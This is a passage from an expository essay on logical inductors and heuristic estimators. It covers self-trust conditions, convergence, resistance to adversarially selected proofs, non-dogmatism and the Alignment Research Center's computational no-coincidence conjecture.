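Until the deductive process lists the theorem connecting the three sentences, the trader could lose 60 cents in some plausible world, so it waits for that theorem before trading again. If the market repeats the mistake on infinitely many days, the trader gains at least 40 cents each time and never has more than 60 cents at stake, so it exploits the market. The price of "x ≠ z" in a logical inductor therefore can't keep exceeding the sum of the other two prices by any fixed amount.

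This does not correct any single price. A market can make the mistake once, lose 40 cents to this trader, and still be a logical inductor, but someone who wants the variance of X − 2Y + Z in one particular circuit needs a sensible answer the first time. The trader also enforces only an upper limit of 10 cents on "x ≠ z". The maximum-entropy guess of 0.81 corresponds to 9.5 cents, and prices would approach that only if the numbers themselves followed such a pattern.

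### Estimates of later estimates

A Bayesian reasoner cannot predict the direction of its next change of mind. If it expected to raise its estimate tomorrow, it would raise it today. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues want an estimator to have the same property, and they propose two conditions to express it. The first is iterated estimation. If Π′ is a subset of Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

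The outer G has only the arguments in Π′, and it has to estimate what the inner G will output given all the arguments in Π. In the sum of twenty digits, an estimator with only the first proof should predict that its estimate will still be 90.5 after it receives the second, although it will be 90. It could calculate the later estimate exactly by running its own code on both proofs, but it is supposed to use only the arguments it has received.

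The second condition is error orthogonality. If Π₁ and Π₂ are both subsets of Π, then for any expressions X and Y,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

This means that the estimator's estimate of X based on Π₁ should not help predict the error in its estimate of Y based on Π. If the two were correlated, adding some multiple of the estimate of X to the estimate of Y would improve the latter.

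The condition requires Π to contain Π₁ and Π₂. Let Y be the sum of the twenty digits and X the first digit, and suppose that Π and Π₂ are empty but Π₁ contains the proof of the first digit. The estimate of Y from Π is 90. Someone who knows the first digit can partly predict the error in that estimate, because a high first digit makes a high sum more likely. The estimate of the expression above is then 8.25, the variance of a random digit. This happens because Π₁ contains information that Π lacks, not because the estimator is faulty.

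Error orthogonality includes iterated estimation as the case where X is the constant 1, but only with an extra assumption. The assumption is needed because the outer estimator may not treat G(1 | Π₁) as 1 when it appears inside a longer expression, even though the two are equal.

### The matching theorems about inductors

Garrabrant and colleagues prove similar results for inductors. In each of them, an efficient program lists the quantities X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, all between 0 and 1. The theorem on iterated expectations says that an inductor learns what its own current expectations are:

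E_n(E_n(X_n)) − E_n(X_n) approaches 0 as n grows.

The theorem on expected future expectations is the closest match to iterated estimation. Let f(n) be a day later than n that a program can work out in time polynomial in f(n), such as day 2n or day 2ⁿ. Then

E_n(E_f(n)(X_n)) − E_n(X_n) approaches 0 as n grows.

The proofs of both theorems use traders. For the first, suppose a sentence costs 70 cents today, but a share in "today's price of that sentence is above 60 cents" costs only 50 cents. A trader can see that the sentence's price is above 60 cents and buy the share. Prices are computable, so the deductive process eventually proves what today's price was, and the share pays a dollar. A trader's orders must vary continuously with prices, so the inductor may still give the claim an intermediate probability when the sentence's price is very close to the threshold.

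For the second theorem, suppose that an inductor's expectation of X_n is 0.70, but it expects that figure to fall to 0.60 by day f(n). A trader sells X_n for 70 cents by selling a bundle of shares in sentences such as "X_n > 1/2". It then spends 60 cents on a similar bundle that pays whatever the expectation of X_n turns out to be on day f(n). By that day, the expectation may have become 0.35. By the first theorem, the market's estimate of its own current expectation is then accurate, so both bundles cost about 35 cents. The trader buys back the first bundle, sells the second, and keeps about 10 cents. If such gaps kept appearing, it could repeat this forever.

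The trader closes its position at market prices, so it never needs the true value of X_n. The theorem therefore also applies to sentences that nobody can ever prove or refute. The program that lists the quantities may repeat the same one every day, so an inductor eventually stops expecting its price for the twin prime conjecture to drift up or down by any fixed amount between day n and day 2n.

Another theorem corresponds to error orthogonality. Let w be a number between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to day f(n), through a rule that an efficient program writes down. Then

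E_n(X_n × w) − E_n(E_f(n)(X_n) × w) approaches 0 as n grows.

So under the inductor's expectations today, its error on day f(n) is uncorrelated with anything it could calculate in this way from the prices up to then. The proof uses the same trade, with w as the size of the stake.

The self-trust theorem follows from this one. Let A_n be a sentence and p a probability, and choose w to be 0 if the price of A_n on day f(n) is p or less, rising steadily to 1 as the price reaches slightly more than p. Whenever w is above 0, the later price is above p, so the previous theorem, with A_n as the quantity, gives

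E_n(A_n × w) ≥ p × E_n(w), up to an error that approaches 0.

Suppose a logical inductor assigns a 20% probability to its probability for A_n later being clearly above 90%. It must then assign a probability of at least about 18% to that happening and A_n being true. Its current probability for A_n, given that it later becomes this confident, is therefore at least about 90%.

The gradual rise in w prevents a paradox. Let A_n be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day f(n) is at most 90 cents". If the later price is above 90 cents, the sentence is false, so a reasoner who learned this should not trust the later price at all. In an inductor, however, the later price will be very close to 90 cents. Because w rises gradually, it is then almost 0, so both sides of the inequality are close to 0.

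### What would have to change for an estimator

The form of these results carries over well. For both logical inductors and heuristic estimators, a less informed guess about a better-informed guess should equal the less informed guess about the quantity itself, and the better-informed guess's error should be unpredictable. The proofs do not carry over, because each needs a long series of quantities, a trader that can repeat its bet, and a later day when the trader can close its position. An inductor can therefore be badly wrong about its own next estimate on any given day, whereas iterated estimation has to hold exactly for every Y and every pair of argument sets. We could let traders bet against an estimator over a long series of problems, but someone would have to choose the series, just as someone has to choose the distribution when testing for accuracy.

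Inductors have these properties because of how they treat all sentences, whereas an estimator might have them only because its programmer wrote them in. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues point out that G could check whether it was estimating a quantity of the form G(Y | Π) from a subset Π′, and if so return G(Y | Π′). This would satisfy iterated estimation without making any other estimate more reasonable. They compare it to a proof verifier with a special rule for statements such as "if this verifier accepts π as a proof of x, then x". Such statements always have proofs, but the verifier should accept them by checking those proofs in the usual way.

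They leave open whether this trick could work in an estimator that is also linear and respects proofs. The digit sum shows how it might fail. The first four digits are 5, 4, 1 and 9, so the first four proofs bring the estimate to 91. Let Π contain these proofs and an argument ρ, which proves from G's code that G(Y | Π) = 91. (Gödel's method of constructing self-referring sentences allows ρ to describe a set that contains ρ.) Given only ρ, an estimator that respects proofs must estimate G(Y | Π) as 91. But the special rule would return the estimator's current estimate of Y, which is still 90 if ρ does not affect it. To meet both conditions, the estimator would have to raise its estimate of Y to 91 simply because ρ proves that its estimate would be 91 given all of Π.

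Even an estimator that passed such tests might be hard to find using these conditions. The simplest equation they give already contains all of G's code, so they do little to determine what G should return for simple inputs. This was the other reason the researchers turned to accuracy over a distribution.

An estimator that revises an estimate based on what it would conclude later is relying on a form of self-trust, which is strictly limited in proof systems. A proof system has self-trust about a statement if it can prove "if this system proves the statement, then the statement is true". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system can prove this only for statements it can already prove.

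Christiano and colleagues suggest that Löb's theorem need not prevent an estimator from trusting itself. Suppose the estimator receives an argument showing only that there is another argument that would support a high estimate of X. A self-trusting estimator would raise its estimate of X without seeing the second argument, treating its existence as a reason that later arguments could outweigh. It would not have to give a high probability to the general claim "if such an argument exists, then X is large", which is the kind of claim that causes trouble under Löb's theorem.

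Christiano and colleagues give the example of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, but it can prove that any particular finite set of its axioms is consistent. It can also prove that such a proof exists for every finite set. An estimator that accepted ZFC and trusted itself might conclude that every finite set of the axioms is almost certainly consistent. Any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so ZFC itself would almost certainly be consistent. They offer this as speculation, because testing it would require a much clearer idea of how a deductive estimator works.

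## Whether beliefs converge, and whether they can be misled

An estimate can keep changing forever even if no one can predict the direction of its next change. A logical inductor's prices always converge, whatever order the theorems arrive in. Heuristic estimates are not guaranteed to converge, and neither are the credences of many Bayesian reasoners, even if those reasoners learn only true statements.

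### Buying low and selling high

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for any sentence approaches a limit. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying a share whenever the price dropped below 40 cents and selling it the next time the price passed 60. Each round trip would earn at least 20 cents, and the trader would never have more than 40 cents at stake.

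The theorem also covers sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove, because the trader closes every position at the market price. It rules out only endless swings of a fixed size, so a price could still move from 40 to 60 cents and back a billion times before settling.

The order of the theorems doesn't affect convergence either. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an inductor for every deductive process, and a deductive process can be any program that lists more and more sentences. Someone trying to mislead the inductor could write a program that reads each day's prices before choosing the next theorem. That program and the inductor would together still produce a computable list of theorems, and the prices of an inductor built for that list would converge.

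The adversary can still affect where the prices settle. If the process never reveals a theorem or anything that implies it, the theorem's price need not approach a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues also do not show that revealing theorems in two different orders leads to the same limiting price for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

### True arguments that mislead an estimator

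A heuristic estimator has to work with whatever arguments people give it, and even a valid proof can make its estimate less accurate. Christiano and colleagues give an example with three numbers A, B and C, each of which is 1 or −1. Without any arguments, the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises it to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true total is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

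If the three numbers behave like coin tosses, a first proof chosen blindly has a one-in-four chance of making the estimate worse. But someone who has already worked out the numbers can make it worse on purpose. Unless all three are equal, they can increase the error by first proving the value of the number whose sign is opposite to the total's. The effect grows with the number of terms. A million such numbers would typically have a total within 2,000 of 0, but proving the values of only the positive ones would move the estimate to about 500,000. The estimate would return to near the total only after most of the negative values were proved too.

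With an infinite sum, the estimate may never recover. Let

X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …,

where s is a fixed number between 1/2 and 1, and each f(x) is 1 or −1 with no pattern that anyone can find. If the signs were random, this sum would converge with probability 1, because its variance, the sum of all the 1/x²ˢ, is finite. For s = 2/3 the variance is about 3.6, so X is probably within 4 of 0. But the positive terms on their own add up to infinity, and the negative terms to minus infinity.

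Suppose each argument calculates one value of f. The estimator adds up the terms it has been given and counts the rest as 0. For s = 2/3, the positive terms among the first 300,000 or so add up to about 100, so an adversary who presents only those will raise the estimate from 0 to 100. Another 1.2 million arguments, all for negative terms, will bring it down to −100. However many arguments the estimator has received, enough terms remain for another swing in either direction.

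### Why debate and provable bounds do not help

One possible repair is a debate in which one side picks arguments that raise the estimate and the other picks arguments that lower it. This should work for the series above, because the two sides would go through the positive and negative terms at about the same rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore change the series so that f(x) is 2 for a random-looking third of the values of x and −1 for the rest. The average is still 0, and the sum should still converge.

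The two sides take turns to calculate one term each, starting with the largest. With s = 2/3, the side arguing for a high estimate has reached about x = 3,000 by the 1,000th round, because only a third of the values are 2s. Its next argument adds 2/3,000^(2/3), or about 0.0096. The other side has more terms to choose from, so it has only reached about x = 1,500, but its next argument subtracts less, 1/1,500^(2/3) or about 0.0076. The first side has a similar advantage in later rounds, and the differences add up without limit. After a million rounds the estimate is about 60, although X is probably within 6 of 0. Giving the second side two turns for each turn the first side takes would restore the balance, but setting that rule requires knowing the proportions.

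A provable bound on the quantity doesn't fix the problem either. We can use the series with signs of 1 and −1 and s = 2/3 again, but count any total below −1 as −1 and any total above 1 as 1. The answer is then provably between −1 and 1. (Christiano and colleagues word the definition so that this holds even if the series fails to converge.) If an adversary presents negative terms that add up to −100, the remaining terms would have to add up to more than 99 to bring the total above −1. The variance of their sum is at most 3.6, so the probability of this is well below 1%, and the estimate must be close to −1. The adversary can then present enough positive terms to bring the estimate close to 1, and can keep moving it back and forth forever.

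So the bound limits the size of the swings but does not stop them. Probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, but the same selections of terms would still move the probability that X is positive from almost 0 to almost 1 and back.

### Misleading a Bayesian with theorems

Demski's blog post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* describes a similar weakness in many Bayesian reasoners. An adversary, the "troll", shows the reasoner one theorem after another, and the reasoner conditions on each. If the reasoner's credence in a sentence A is strictly between 0 and 1, the troll can push it as close to 0 or 1 as they like. The result applies to credences that a program can calculate, that obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not", and that give every theorem a probability above 0.

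The simplest proof, which is mainly Garrabrant's, has three steps:

1. Some theorem T has a probability of at most 1/2 given A. Otherwise, a program could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by checking which sentences have a probability above 1/2 given A. No program can do this, even if it is free to give either answer for sentences that are neither.
2. The adversary shows the reasoner "A implies T", which is a theorem because T is.
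3. "A implies T" is automatically true when A is false, so the update removes nothing from the probability of "not A". It does remove the cases where A is true and T is false, which make up at least half the probability of A. The odds on A therefore fall by at least half.

Suppose the credence in A starts at 60% and T has probability exactly 1/2 given A. The update leaves 0.3 for A and 0.4 for "not A", so the credence in A falls to 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. Ten such theorems bring it below 0.2%. The adversary can raise it again by using the same method on "not A".

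The adversary misleads by choosing to prove "A implies T" instead of T itself. If T also has a probability of 1/2 given "not A", a proof of T would leave the credence in A unchanged. Demski compares this to a real-life example, the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this hard to believe may come to doubt the axiom.

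For some sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove, the adversary can keep the reasoner's credence oscillating forever. If A is a theorem, the adversary can hold the credence in A close to 0 until the reasoner sees a proof of A. Demski worried more about mathematicians misleading themselves than about hostile outsiders, because mathematicians also have to choose which proofs to look at next.

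Conditioning on the fact that T has a proof, instead of on T itself, does not solve the problem. Demski proves a similar result for reasoners who condition this way and whose credences also respect a standard logic of provability. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, however, he calls that model of limited reasoning "highly questionable". Another follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, sketches an argument that such manipulation is fairly easy, since an adversary without the computing power to find theorems that halve the odds could use a series of weaker ones.

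### Eisenstat's resistant prior

Sam Eisenstat found a way for a Bayesian to resist being misled, which Demski explains in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. Eisenstat's method builds on Demski's random theories, in which a process draws sentences from a fixed distribution and discards any that contradict the ones already kept. Eisenstat's version discards a sentence only if the contradiction follows from the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone. A program can always check this, so it can calculate the credences to any desired accuracy.

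More importantly, Eisenstat changes what the reasoner conditions on by treating the random series of sentences as a model of the order in which the reasoner will hear them. When the reasoner hears that T is a theorem, it conditions on T being the next sentence in the series, not merely on T being true. Its credence in A is then the probability that A will turn out true if the random draws continue from what it has heard so far.

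Let μ(A) be the chance of drawing A. Until the announced theorems settle A, the next draw could always be A itself, so the credence in A is at least μ(A), however the theorems are selected. By the same reasoning applied to not A, it is at most 1 − μ(not A).

A small example shows the difference between the two kinds of update. Suppose the language contains A, ten unrelated sentences T₁ to T₁₀, and the negations of all eleven, each with a 1/22 chance on every draw. It also contains implications such as "A implies T₁", with negligible chances. An adversary announces all ten implications, from "A implies T₁" to "A implies T₁₀". A reasoner who conditions on their truth lowers the credence in A from 50% to 1/1,025, because A can now be true only if all ten other sentences are true.

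For Eisenstat's reasoner, A has a 1/22 chance of coming up on the next draw, which would settle it as true regardless of the implications. A could also come up after some of the Ts, as long as none of their negations comes up first. Adding the probabilities of these cases gives A a credence of about 9%.

Credences under Eisenstat's prior also converge. For any sentence A and any small margin of error, there is a finite set of sentences such that the process will almost certainly settle A by drawing only from that set. The sentences in the set have only finitely many combinations of truth values, so the announced theorems eventually stop ruling out more combinations. After that, new theorems can affect A only through sentences outside the set, and they change its credence by less than the margin.

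The reasoner's limiting credences depend only on which sentences it eventually hears, not on their order. The convergence theorem for logical inductors gives a weaker guarantee about order. If the sentences include every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limiting credences are fully coherent and give every theorem probability 1.

The protection is weak for most sentences. As a reader points out in a comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, the chances μ must sum to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a chance above any given level. At most 100 sentences can have a chance of 1% or more, so the guarantee allows the credences in nearly all the others to swing between 1% and 99%. The swings must eventually die down, but they could first mislead the reasoner about a great many sentences.

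Another comment in the same discussion calls the solution "a bit cheaty" because the reasoner never learns that someone is selecting the theorems it hears. It still expects the next theorem to be a random draw, no matter how many one-sided ones it has heard.

### What an estimator could borrow

An inductor resists selective evidence because it weighs its sources by their past success. Suppose prices followed the most recently presented arguments, and one trader took each argument at face value. It would buy A at 90 cents after arguments in favour and sell at 10 cents after arguments against, losing 80 cents each time, until it ran out of money and stopped influencing the price. This protection takes time, and it depends on a record of past success that a heuristic estimator does not have.

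The definition of an estimator includes no assumptions about who chose its arguments. As a result, the estimator has no good way to discount selectively chosen terms in the infinite series. Linearity and respect for proofs require it to count each calculated term in full, and nothing in the arguments connects those terms to the ones that weren't calculated.

Knowing how the adversary chose the terms could solve the problem completely. If we knew that they had calculated the first 300,000 terms and shown us all the positive ones, we would know that the rest were negative and could work out the sum so far exactly. Christiano and colleagues agree that robust estimates from untrusted arguments require beliefs about how someone selected the arguments. For example, if we know that someone picked an argument to make an estimate as high as possible, we should take into account that they found nothing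 stronger. Demski makes a similar point about balls drawn from a pit, where what we can infer from the colours depends on whether someone is drawing at random, but he had not found a good way to model the selection of proofs.

Part of Eisenstat's method looks compatible with an estimator. After any number of announcements, his credences depend only on which sentences have been announced, just as G's estimates must not depend on the order or repetition of its arguments. But his credences converge because sentences that are very unlikely to be announced hardly affect the credence in A. In the infinite series, distant terms are each tiny, but their combined effect never becomes negligible, so an estimator would have to ignore valid calculations to be as stable.

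Christiano and colleagues reply that the problem seems to be confined to "poorly behaved" quantities. It arises in the infinite series because the sizes of the terms add up to infinity. If s were 2, the sizes would add up to about 1.64, and once someone had calculated the first 100 terms, the rest could move the estimate by only about 0.01. They suggest that some similar condition might guarantee convergence in general, but they don't know how to define it, and they are disappointed that a provable bound is not enough.

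The reply is plausible for the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶, one of their test cases. An adversary could list twin primes and leave out the failures. Each pair on the list would raise the estimate by about one, but the estimate is about 5 × 10⁷², so even a 1% change would take about 5 × 10⁷⁰ pairs. No computer could produce such a list. A short argument that covers many cases at once might still mislead. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that if subtler selection caused trouble for arbitrary quantities, it would call their whole project into question.

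Demski's theorem is a reason for caution because the adversary can attack an ordinary sentence, such as a claim about a single long calculation. The theorem does not apply directly to estimators, which may be incoherent about connections not covered by any argument. But an estimator that used Bayesian conditioning to update on each new proof could have the same weakness.

Later work has not settled whether the reply is right. In 2024, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues still listed selected arguments as an obstacle to finding a reasonable estimator, separate from the difficulty of merging arguments. They ask what G should return if an argument calculates all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones. G could add up the positive terms, with a separate measure of quality to mark the argument as poor, or G could be required to detect the selection. For the first option, they suggest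 Hilton's "surprise accounting", which penalizes long arguments much as the rough score for circuit explanations does. This would help people search for good arguments to give to G, but a selective argument could still mislead G.

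## Whether unproved statements always keep some probability

A Bayesian who gives a sentence probability 0 can never raise it, whatever the evidence. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised reserving 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Under logical uncertainty the rule becomes non-dogmatism, which forbids giving probability 0 to a sentence that nobody has disproved, or 1 to a sentence that nobody has proved. Logical inductors follow a version of this rule, as do most Bayesian priors over sentences. A heuristic estimator may break it, since the presumption of independence gives the twin prime conjecture probability 1 and its negation 0.

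### What a logical inductor never rules out

On any particular day, a logical inductor can assign probability 0 or 1 to a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute, so the theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues concerns its limiting prices. The limiting price P_∞(A) is above 0 if the axioms do not refute A, and below 1 if they do not prove A.

Suppose the axioms did not refute A, but its price fell towards 0. A trader with one dollar could spend 50 cents on A when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. Each purchase would buy at least one share, and the trader would never spend more than its dollar. On every day, A is true in some plausible world, where each share is worth a dollar. The trader's plausible net worth would therefore grow without limit, even if no share ever paid out.

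Garrabrant and colleagues also show that, in the limit, this probability stays above C × 2^(−κ(A)), where κ(A) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints A, and C is the same for every sentence. The guaranteed minimum is therefore higher for sentences that are simpler to describe.

A theory with infinitely many axioms, such as the set theory ZFC, can have probability zero even if each axiom has positive probability. If a reasoner gave each axiom an independent probability of 1/2, the probability that the first n were all true would be 2⁻ⁿ, which tends to zero. A logical inductor rules this out, provided that the axioms together are consistent with what the deductive process proves. The limiting probability that the first n axioms are all true then stays above a fixed positive number for every n. An inductor that starts without set theory can therefore adopt it later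 by conditioning on its axioms, and the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the larger theory.

This protection applies to false sentences as well as true ones. If the axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor disprove the twin prime conjecture, its price converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1, whether or not there are infinitely many twin primes.

### Heuristic soundness

A probability of 0 is less of a problem for a heuristic estimator than for a Bayesian. The estimator computes each estimate afresh from all the arguments it has, so a new argument can raise the estimate from 0. But a true statement might get probability 0 when no argument exists that would raise it. Christiano and colleagues propose a condition that rules this out.

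Imagine a sceptic and a defender of a statement φ. The sceptic presents any finite set of arguments Π, and the defender then adds as many more as they like. The statement is heuristically plausible if the defender can always bring the estimate above some fixed positive level:

inf_Π sup_{Π′ ⊇ Π} G(φ | Π′) > 0.

The "sup" is the highest level the defender can approach after the sceptic has finished, and the "inf" is the lowest the sceptic can make that level. An estimator is heuristically sound if every true statement is plausible.

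The argument from the density of the primes makes it implausible that there are only finitely many twin primes, unless someone can show that x being prime makes x + 2 much less likely to be prime. If there were only finitely many, a sound estimator would have to accept some argument of that kind.

Requiring a probability above 0 is a strong condition for statements about every whole number. Suppose that, according to the best arguments, each number n above 1 has an independent 1/n chance of being an exception. The probability of no exceptions up to N is then 1/N, which approaches 0 as N grows, so the general statement gets probability 0. If the chance is 1/n² instead, the probability of no exceptions never falls below 1/2. The condition therefore implies that whenever a checkable property holds for every number, there is an argument that exceptions become rare quickly enough. For Goldbach's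 conjecture, the density of the primes provides such an argument.

Christiano and colleagues expect that nobody will be able to prove an interesting estimator sound, because that would require proving that no general statement is true by coincidence. They would be content with one that is plausibly sound.

An estimator can also be sound for uninteresting reasons. It could be non-dogmatic, keeping a little probability for every statement until it is given a disproof. It could defer to the longest argument, so the defender would always win by speaking last. It could accept lists of examples, which never run out for a true general statement. Or it could always reserve some probability for undiscovered reasons, whether or not any exist. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator that is sound without relying on any of these. They ask whether non-dogmatism is a basic principle of reasoning, so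 that any sentence might be true "just because", or whether true statements always have reasons that an estimator could recognize.

They also suggest that a true statement φ should keep a probability of more than ε × 2^(−|φ|), where |φ| is the length of φ in bits and ε is a small constant. With a suitable binary code for sentences, the numbers 2^(−|φ|) add up to at most 1. If the estimates are well calibrated, the expected number of true sentences below the threshold is then less than ε. A much higher threshold would be unreasonable because some definable numbers have binary digits that no program can predict better than chance. The true statement of the first k digits of such a number deserves a probability of only about 2⁻ᵏ.

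This threshold has nearly the same form as the lower limit on an inductor's prices. But an inductor must give at least that much probability to every sentence its axioms neither prove nor disprove, whether true or false, while a sound estimator must do so only for true sentences. The estimator can therefore be more decisive, but only if true sentences have reasons for being true.

### Chebyshev's bias

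The mathematician Timothy Gowers has defended the idea that unproved statements always keep some probability. His no-coincidence principle holds that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) illustrates this with the digits of π. If 11% of the digits were 3s instead of the expected 10%, there should be an explanation that makes this unsurprising, even if it falls short of a proof.

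Chebyshev's bias is a real example. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes with remainder 3 tend to be ahead in the count, though one would expect the two kinds to be equally common. Below 100, primes with remainder 3 lead by 13 to 11, and those with remainder 1 first take the lead at 26,861.

The 3s lead because the even split applies to primes and powers of primes taken together, with each square of a prime counting as half a prime. The square of an odd number always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the squares all join the 1s, and extra primes among the 3s balance them. There are 1,228 squares of odd primes below 100 million, so the 3s should lead by about 614, but their actual lead is 446.

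Older texts call this explanation conditional on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the primes can stray from an even split among remainders. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof also covers a generalisation to a family of functions that help describe primes. These are the Dirichlet L-functions, which the explanation relies on. It is therefore a theorem that the lead of the 3s below x averages about √x/ln x when each tenfold range of x gets equal weight.

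In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak derived the sharper claim, that the 3s are ahead about 99.6% of the time on the same scale, from two assumptions. The first is the generalised hypothesis, which puts the relevant zeros of the L-functions (the points where these functions equal 0) on a single line. The second is that no whole-number combination of these zeros' heights on the line adds up to 0, apart from trivial ones. The second assumption does not follow from the first, so the 99.6% figure is still conditional.

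Chebyshev's bias supports Gowers's principle, although Christiano and colleagues believe that mathematicians took many decades to recognize the reason for the bias. They nevertheless judge that most well-studied regularities now have adequate explanations, and that a thorough investigation of an unexplained one would probably succeed within months or perhaps years. This judgment is based on their impression, without a count of cases, and it is hard to say what evidence would contradict it without a definition of an explanation.

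### A conjecture about circuits

The Alignment Research Center tried to turn the principle into a statement that could be true or false. It uses reversible circuits, in which every gate sends different inputs to different outputs, so that the whole circuit only shuffles the possible strings of bits. Let C be a reversible circuit on 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program V, which reads a circuit and a string of advice π, such that:

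- if P(C) is true, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

P(C) would be an outrageous coincidence if C shuffled strings at random. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that does too. The probability that none does is about e^(−2ⁿ), or about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. But some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. If C flips every bit, for example, an input ending in zeros always gives an output ending in ones. The conjecture implies that every circuit with the property has a feature that short advice can identify and that most random circuits lack.

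V may also accept some circuits for which P(C) is false. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. P(C) then has about a 1/e, or 37%, chance of being true. V has to accept the circuits of this type for which P(C) is true, and the only advice available may be that the first n bits stay the same. That advice is equally true of the circuits for which P(C) is false, so V may accept them too. The advice only has to show that P(C) would not be an outrageous coincidence, which is also all that someone defending a heuristically plausible statement has to show.

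An earlier version of the conjecture used circuits that return 1 on every input. V could then have ignored the advice and tried a few random inputs, which would have made the conjecture true for an uninteresting reason. In the reversible version, a random circuit violates the property on only about one in 2ⁿ eligible inputs, so random trials would take too long. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a cleverer form of sampling might still trivialize the conjecture, in which case the center would revise the statement.

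To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every candidate V fails, either by missing circuits that have the property or by accepting too many random ones. A single puzzling circuit would not be enough, because a programmer could add it to V as a special case. Neyman points out that a disproof could show, without identifying any such circuit, that every V misses some circuit with the property.

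A disproof would also have large consequences, because it would show that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ. If NP = coNP, then whenever solutions to a type of puzzle are easy to check, there are also short, checkable proofs that a puzzle of that type has no solution. The conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP if its second condition required V to reject every circuit without the property. NP = coNP would also imply the 99% version, as long as the property is rare among random circuits.

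The rarity of the property is an assumption. Hilton thinks it is very likely true, because it follows from the widely held conjecture that no efficient test can distinguish random reversible circuits from random shuffles. If the property were not rare, P(C) would not be an outrageous coincidence, and he thinks the Center would have to abandon its no-coincidence conjecture.

There is little evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the reason for the property was obvious from looking at the circuit, but small circuits have little room for a complicated reason. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms, given a further assumption. The Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of ZFC, since nobody could rule out that some circuit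 has the property by chance. It wants to know whether the conjecture is true, because its research on neural networks assumes that their surprising behaviour has an explanation.

### Sentences that no finite check settles

A finite search can always settle P(C), however long it takes, but many mathematical statements concern infinitely many numbers. Christiano and colleagues suspect that unprovable truths are common among such statements. Let f be a complicated function that gives each whole number a 0 or a 1 with no apparent pattern, and consider the sentence "for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N values are 1s". If the values behave like coin tosses, the chance that this fails is about 4 in 10²⁹. A proof would need some structure in f, and f may have none, but an estimator could still be nearly certain of the sentence.

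Logicians classify sentences of arithmetic by how their quantifiers alternate. A Π₁ sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, states that every number has some property that a program can check, so one counterexample refutes it. A Π₂ sentence states that for every number n there is a number m with some checkable relation to n. The twin prime conjecture is Π₂ because it states that for every n there is a pair of twin primes above n, and no finite calculation can settle it.

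One might want a reasoner to approach certainty about a true Π₁ sentence as it sees more and more examples. In 2014 MIRI released a report in which Will Sawin and Demski prove that this has a price. If a program's credences converge to 1 for every true Π₁ sentence and meet some plausible coherence conditions, they converge to arbitrarily low values for some short true Π₂ sentences. A short argument shows how this can happen:

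1. If a Π₂ sentence is false, some n has no suitable m. The statement that this n has none is a true Π₁ sentence, so its credence approaches 1, and the credence in the false Π₂ sentence approaches 0.
2. Suppose every true Π₂ sentence kept a credence of at least 1% in the limit. A program could then guess "true" whenever the current credence was above 0.5%, and its guesses would eventually be right for every Π₂ sentence.
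3. No program can achieve this. "This program halts on every input" is a Π₂ sentence, and Turing's work on the halting problem extends to show that no computable series of guesses settles on the right answer for every program.

The argument works with any positive number in place of 1%. Gaifman's condition requires the same confidence in Π₁ sentences, so it has this problem. A logical inductor does not satisfy the premise, because it never becomes certain of a Π₁ truth that its axioms cannot prove. This doubt lets it keep some probability for every true Π₂ sentence.

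Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, propose a market that would price truth directly. They object that a logical inductor depends on a chosen set of axioms and makes no use of the meaning of "for every" and "there is". The market cannot simply pay out each day according to whether a sentence holds for the numbers up to that day's limit, because "some number is at least as large as every number" is true up to any limit but false overall.

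Their solution adapts a game devised by Hintikka, played between a Verifier and a Falsifier. At each "there is" in a sentence, the Verifier names a finite set of candidates, and at each "for every", the Falsifier names a finite set of challenges. This leaves a claim that a computer can check. The Verifier wins a dollar if the claim is true, and otherwise the Falsifier wins it. For the twin prime conjecture, the Falsifier might name 1,000, and the Verifier could answer with the twin primes 1,019 and 1,021. The price of a sentence is what traders will pay to play the Verifier.

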